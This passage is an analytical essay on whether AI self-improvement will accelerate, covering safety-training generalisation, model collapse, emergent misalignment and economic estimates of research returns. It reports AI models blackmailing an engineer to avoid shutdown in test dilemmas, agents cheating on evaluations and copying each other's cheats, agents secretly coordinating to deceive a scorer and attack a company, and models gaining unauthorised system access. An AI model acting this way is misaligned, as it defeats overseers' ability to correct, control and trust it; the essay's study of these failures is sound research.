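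Monitoring may be getting harder too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that faults become harder to detect as models improve is stronger than the evidence that they become more common.

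### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Some faults appear because an AI system's uses change faster than its safety training. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behavior mostly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations that didn't involve software tools. This had been enough while people used Claude mainly as a chatbot, but Claude 4 also worked as an agent that used such tools.

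This is the closest parallel in AI to Nesse's "wrenching transition", in which selection for language and culture disturbed older systems in the brain. The new abilities developed before the safeguards had adapted to them. Unlike natural selection, Anthropic could look for where the safeguards fell short and try several fixes within months.

Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of extra training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional dilemmas and the amount of training text in tokens.

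| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. But training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and it led to better behaviour on a broader automated assessment. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

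By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas much like the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on dilemmas that resemble a test can hide a general fault by removing only the misbehavior that developers measure.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that only some methods carry over. But those experiments used older models and few tests, whereas Lindsey drew on later models and real incidents. A company that builds a new model every few months cannot assume that training that worked last year will still work.

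### How can faults pass from one generation to the next?

When a new model learns from text that an older one wrote, errors can accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect, which they called model collapse, in a 2023 paper that *Nature* published in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second copy on text from the first, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval churches with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

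When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of those documents contains the fact is 37 per cent, and if none does, later models cannot learn it. Small animal populations lose rare genes by chance in the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in 2024 that even a tiny share of generated text can stop a larger training set from producing a better model.

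Collapse depends on whether developers keep the old data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, the nth generation's output is only 1/n of the total and adds only 1/n² as much error as the first generation's. The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. In experiments with language models, keeping the original data also prevented collapse.

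Developers can also check generated text before training on it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and does worse elsewhere. A system that judges its own work may reward its own mistakes. DeepSeek's smaller models improved by learning from R1's answers, so model collapse is an avoidable result of careless training.

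Checking training data won't necessarily remove every fault. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the lists contained nothing about animals. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect generally required both models to start from the same parameters, which is likely when a company develops several versions from one pretrained model.

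Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

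Reward hacking can spread within a model in the same way. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the change can be reversed. OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples largely restored a model with emergent misalignment.

Faults can spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents, in which agents could see one another's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work. Human genes cannot spread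 a disorder from one adult to another.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026. By Faisal's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a security test, and they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Testing, discarding and going back

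Natural selection cannot avoid some failures in every generation, as in the cliff-edge model of birth. AI developers can test a single model and discard it if it fails. They can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users and restored the previous model within days.

If tests miss a fault in a model, every copy inherits it. A fault that appears in three of every 1,000 tasks has a 5 per cent chance of escaping 1,000 tests. Copies of the model might then do 100 million tasks, and the fault would appear in about 300,000 of them. People differ genetically, so a harmful mutation usually affects one family, and a situation that disables one person may leave others unharmed, whereas identical copies of a model may all fail in the same situation at once.

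Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that developers will remove it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in published reports on earlier models.

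Returning to an earlier version is also harder once a faulty model has helped to build others. Suppose each generation takes three months and developers discover a fault that entered three generations ago. Withdrawing only the latest model would leave the fault in the earlier ones, so the developers might have to go back nine months and check all the training data, code and experimental results that the faulty models produced. A competitor could use those nine months to get ahead, which gives a company a reason to fix only the symptoms.

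AI could help with repairs. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, including violations of privacy. For each kind, Claude found a fix that improved the models' scores without reducing their abilities. But these were scores on public benchmarks, and the case of Sonnet 4.5 had already shown that a model can score well and still have a fault elsewhere.

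### Would instability slow self-improvement?

Some faults would slow AI research by spoiling its results. If agents fake experiments or copy one another's mistakes, people or other AI systems have to spend time checking their work. Developers would notice the slowdown and have a strong commercial reason to fix the cause.

If such faults spoil a constant share of the research, k in Ord's equation falls, which slows progress, but r stays the same. If half the results were always useless, progress would take twice as long but could still accelerate. Acceleration would stop only if the useless share grew with capability. If r were 1.2, for example, the useful share would have to fall by about 13 per cent each time capability doubled to bring r down to 1. AISI's tests and Gray Swan's rates show no sign of a steady rise in cheating, though neither measured the quality of AI research.

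Other faults would not impair the research. A model with a harmful aim might still write excellent code and run honest experiments, so its successors would arrive on schedule and might inherit the aim. Emergent misalignment and the owl experiment suggest two ways this could happen without anyone intending it. This kind of instability would make self-improvement more dangerous without slowing it, unless developers stopped to fix the fault after finding it.

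## What do measurements of AI research show about self-improvement?

Faults in AI systems may make self-improvement more dangerous, but whether it speeds up depends mainly on how much research benefits from better AI and how much harder each new improvement is to find. The history of the brain provides only indirect evidence about either. Since coding agents became widely used in 2025, economists and AI companies have begun to measure both.

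### The return to research

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency. If developers learn to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, A triples. R is research effort, which includes people, AI systems that do research and the computing power for experiments. As in Ord's version, λ measures how much extra effort contributes, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Economists have found that steady progress takes ever more effort in industries from farming to chipmaking.

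Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research, without measuring λ and β separately. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, it must be growing λ/β times as fast as research effort. They put the ratio at 1, based on estimates that efficiency, research staff and the supply of chips each roughly tripled every year.

A return of 1 means that λ equals β. In Ord's model, AI that did all the research using a fixed stock of computers would then improve exponentially, which is the borderline between slowing down and speeding up. Yudkowsky reached the same borderline from his reading of the fossil record, though his data were much vaguer.

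### From better AI to faster research

AI still does only part of the research, so the economists also need to know how much a more capable model adds. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms again. Each link has an elasticity, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the three multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

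Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. In past data, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

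Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

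### How reliable is the estimate?

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it.

The fourfold gain, however, comes from asking people how productive they feel, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points is about 4 per cent per point, below either threshold.

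The average gain per point can also differ from the most recent gain. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

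The leading AI companies have most of the missing data. Outsiders do not know how quickly these companies' algorithms are improving, how much the companies spend on running AI systems that do research, or what share of technical advances comes from AI.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

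This is the most direct evidence so far that the loop from AI back to AI research matters. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. And a doubling in speed is not necessarily self-sustaining. If AI made research twice as fast but then provided no further speedup, progress would stay twice as fast without accelerating.

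### More AI workers or more capable ones?

Jones's model treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

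Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, just as a firm whose 1,000 programmers all learn accounting still has only 1,000 workers to do both jobs.

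He measures efficiency by estimating how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed test score has fallen. The work a chip can do grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the self-improvement loop going.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If 40 per cent of the work still required people, one doubling would reduce that share to 16 per cent and another to about 6. He attributes slightly less than half of the rise in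 time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power.

| | Estimated return | 95% range | Needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Above 1 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | Above 1 |

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. The more robust result is that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

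His estimate for capability assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. But choosing which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than programming that would take a person two days. If so, the remaining human work would shrink more slowly than he calculates, and capability could be the bottleneck after all. Time horizons are also becoming difficult to measure. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

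### Computing power as a metabolic budget

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development. Adding many AI researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips.

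How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use 2 per cent more labour per chip when labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to chips. The table shows what happens if labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same.

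| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace computing power) | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

At 0.5, extra labour could at most double the output. This is the same limit as in Yudkowsky's example of hot dogs and buns, with AI researchers corresponding to the free buns.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed. Tadepalli reports that the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If small experiments are enough, researchers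 can run many of them on the chips they have, but if an idea has to be tried at close to full size, each test needs more computing power as models grow.

Training can be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some algorithmic advances may therefore help only with more computing power. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of advances they could use.

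A company's chips resemble an animal's energy supply, because training, experiments and AI researchers all draw on the same limited supply. The two arguments about returns also share an assumption. Yudkowsky supposed that selection evens out the marginal return on energy across organs. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that companies do the same with money, so the share they spend on each input shows how much it contributes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the assumption holds, OpenAI now sees much more value in AI labour than it used to.

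An AI researcher who finds a way to train models with less computing power also reduces the computing power needed for every later experiment, whereas a cleverer brain did not make an animal's other organs use less energy. The company can therefore run more experiments even before it buys more chips, unless experiments have to grow as fast as efficiency does.

### Can AI produce its own training data?

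A shortage of training data could also slow self-improvement, even if chips were plentiful. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former policy researcher Tom Reed argues that much of what AI researchers and engineers know has never been written down, so someone would have to record it. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail and several years of small delays would follow.

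Companies can generate endless practice problems when a computer can check the answers, but they still depend on experts for other kinds of problems. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds simulated tasks for training AI, says that the supply of skilled people limits how many tasks the company can build, and that working too fast produces "slop".

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies that AI could become able to learn from less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a self-driving car needs, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. He expects automated researchers to find such a method quickly and thinks it would work across fields.

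The human brain shows that such learning is possible, but not that anyone can discover how to do it in months. Evolution also took a very long time to prepare the brain for those 20 hours. The two sides mostly disagree about how long the data problem would delay AI, and a delay of several years would rule out the fastest scenarios.

### What AI already does at Anthropic

The evidence from practice is strongest for engineering. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better. The fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used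 is the median answer from 130 of Anthropic's research staff.

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast.

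A better test assigns people to AI models at random. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so changing the AI assistant alone made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with only one task, on which progress was easy to measure.

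Evidence about research judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Picking moments when the researchers had chosen badly favoured the models. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

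Anthropic argues that research will keep speeding up even if AI never learns to choose good problems, because most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true for a while, but Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If people still had to do 5 per cent of the work at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 20 times, which would be enormous but not self-sustaining.

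### Can agents do open-ended research?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

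Both were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty machines. They began with ideas much like the human authors' but gave up on them after small, inadequate tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as human reviewers did, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach.

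The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions, but a second trial with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. No one knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research of this kind.

In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether newer models could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents are therefore also weak at some work that is easy to score.

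AI agents did much better on another problem with a clear score. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance that is normally lost with a weak supervisor, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who spent about a week on it. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

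Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

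So a model with a high score on the index may still produce work that a research organisation would not accept from its own staff. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration uses the same index, so a one-point gain may be a poor guide to how much a better model adds to research.

### "Lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but expects progress to be more linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that friction uses up much of the gain in each round. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error rate, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. He compares these agents with earlier software that designed neural networks automatically, which caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

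Adding agents also has diminishing returns. Three or four working in parallel help a researcher a great deal, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. Company leaders still have to decide which projects get expensive computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues' model includes a version of the first problem. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that part's computation to nothing, efficiency would only double. Progress would go through what they call a growth spurt, speeding up for a while and then stalling until AI learned to improve the other part.

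The frictions Lambert describes are real, and agents' failures at open-ended research support his view of what they lack. His case against acceleration is weaker, because friction that takes a constant share of each gain slows progress without changing r. His argument requires friction to increase as AI improves. Better models could also take over some of the management that now limits how many agents a person can use. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed does not fit a linear trend, though a temporary speedup could explain it.

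*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Most expected AI to progress from assisting programmers to doing research by itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about explosive growth, with academics more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their products.

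The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the results above, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, which would make self-improvement even harder for outsiders to measure.

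### Does AI stall near the human level?

AI has already gone beyond human ability in mathematics, even though it learns largely from what people have written. The limit on human brain size has therefore not kept AI near human ability in that field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and helped to solve long-open problems.

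Mathematicians had not solved those problems by themselves, so AI's contribution is evidence against a general ceiling at the human level. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a system can try thousands of arguments and use a proof checker, such as Lean, to reject the invalid ones. Researchers have no such checker for a new training method. They have to test it with experiments on chips, and a method that works in those experiments may still fail in a larger model.

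An AI model that is strong in one field may not be equally strong in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Surpassing people in a field does not make an AI better at improving itself. The program AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself, but it could not design a better learning program. Conversely, thousands of cheap agents could speed up AI research a great deal even if none were better than an ordinary engineer.

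Yudkowsky's distinction between two kinds of return also applies to AI. Greater intelligence did not always bring a hominin more descendants. Similarly, a model's ability to solve long-standing mathematical problems speeds up self-improvement only if that ability also helps to build a better model.
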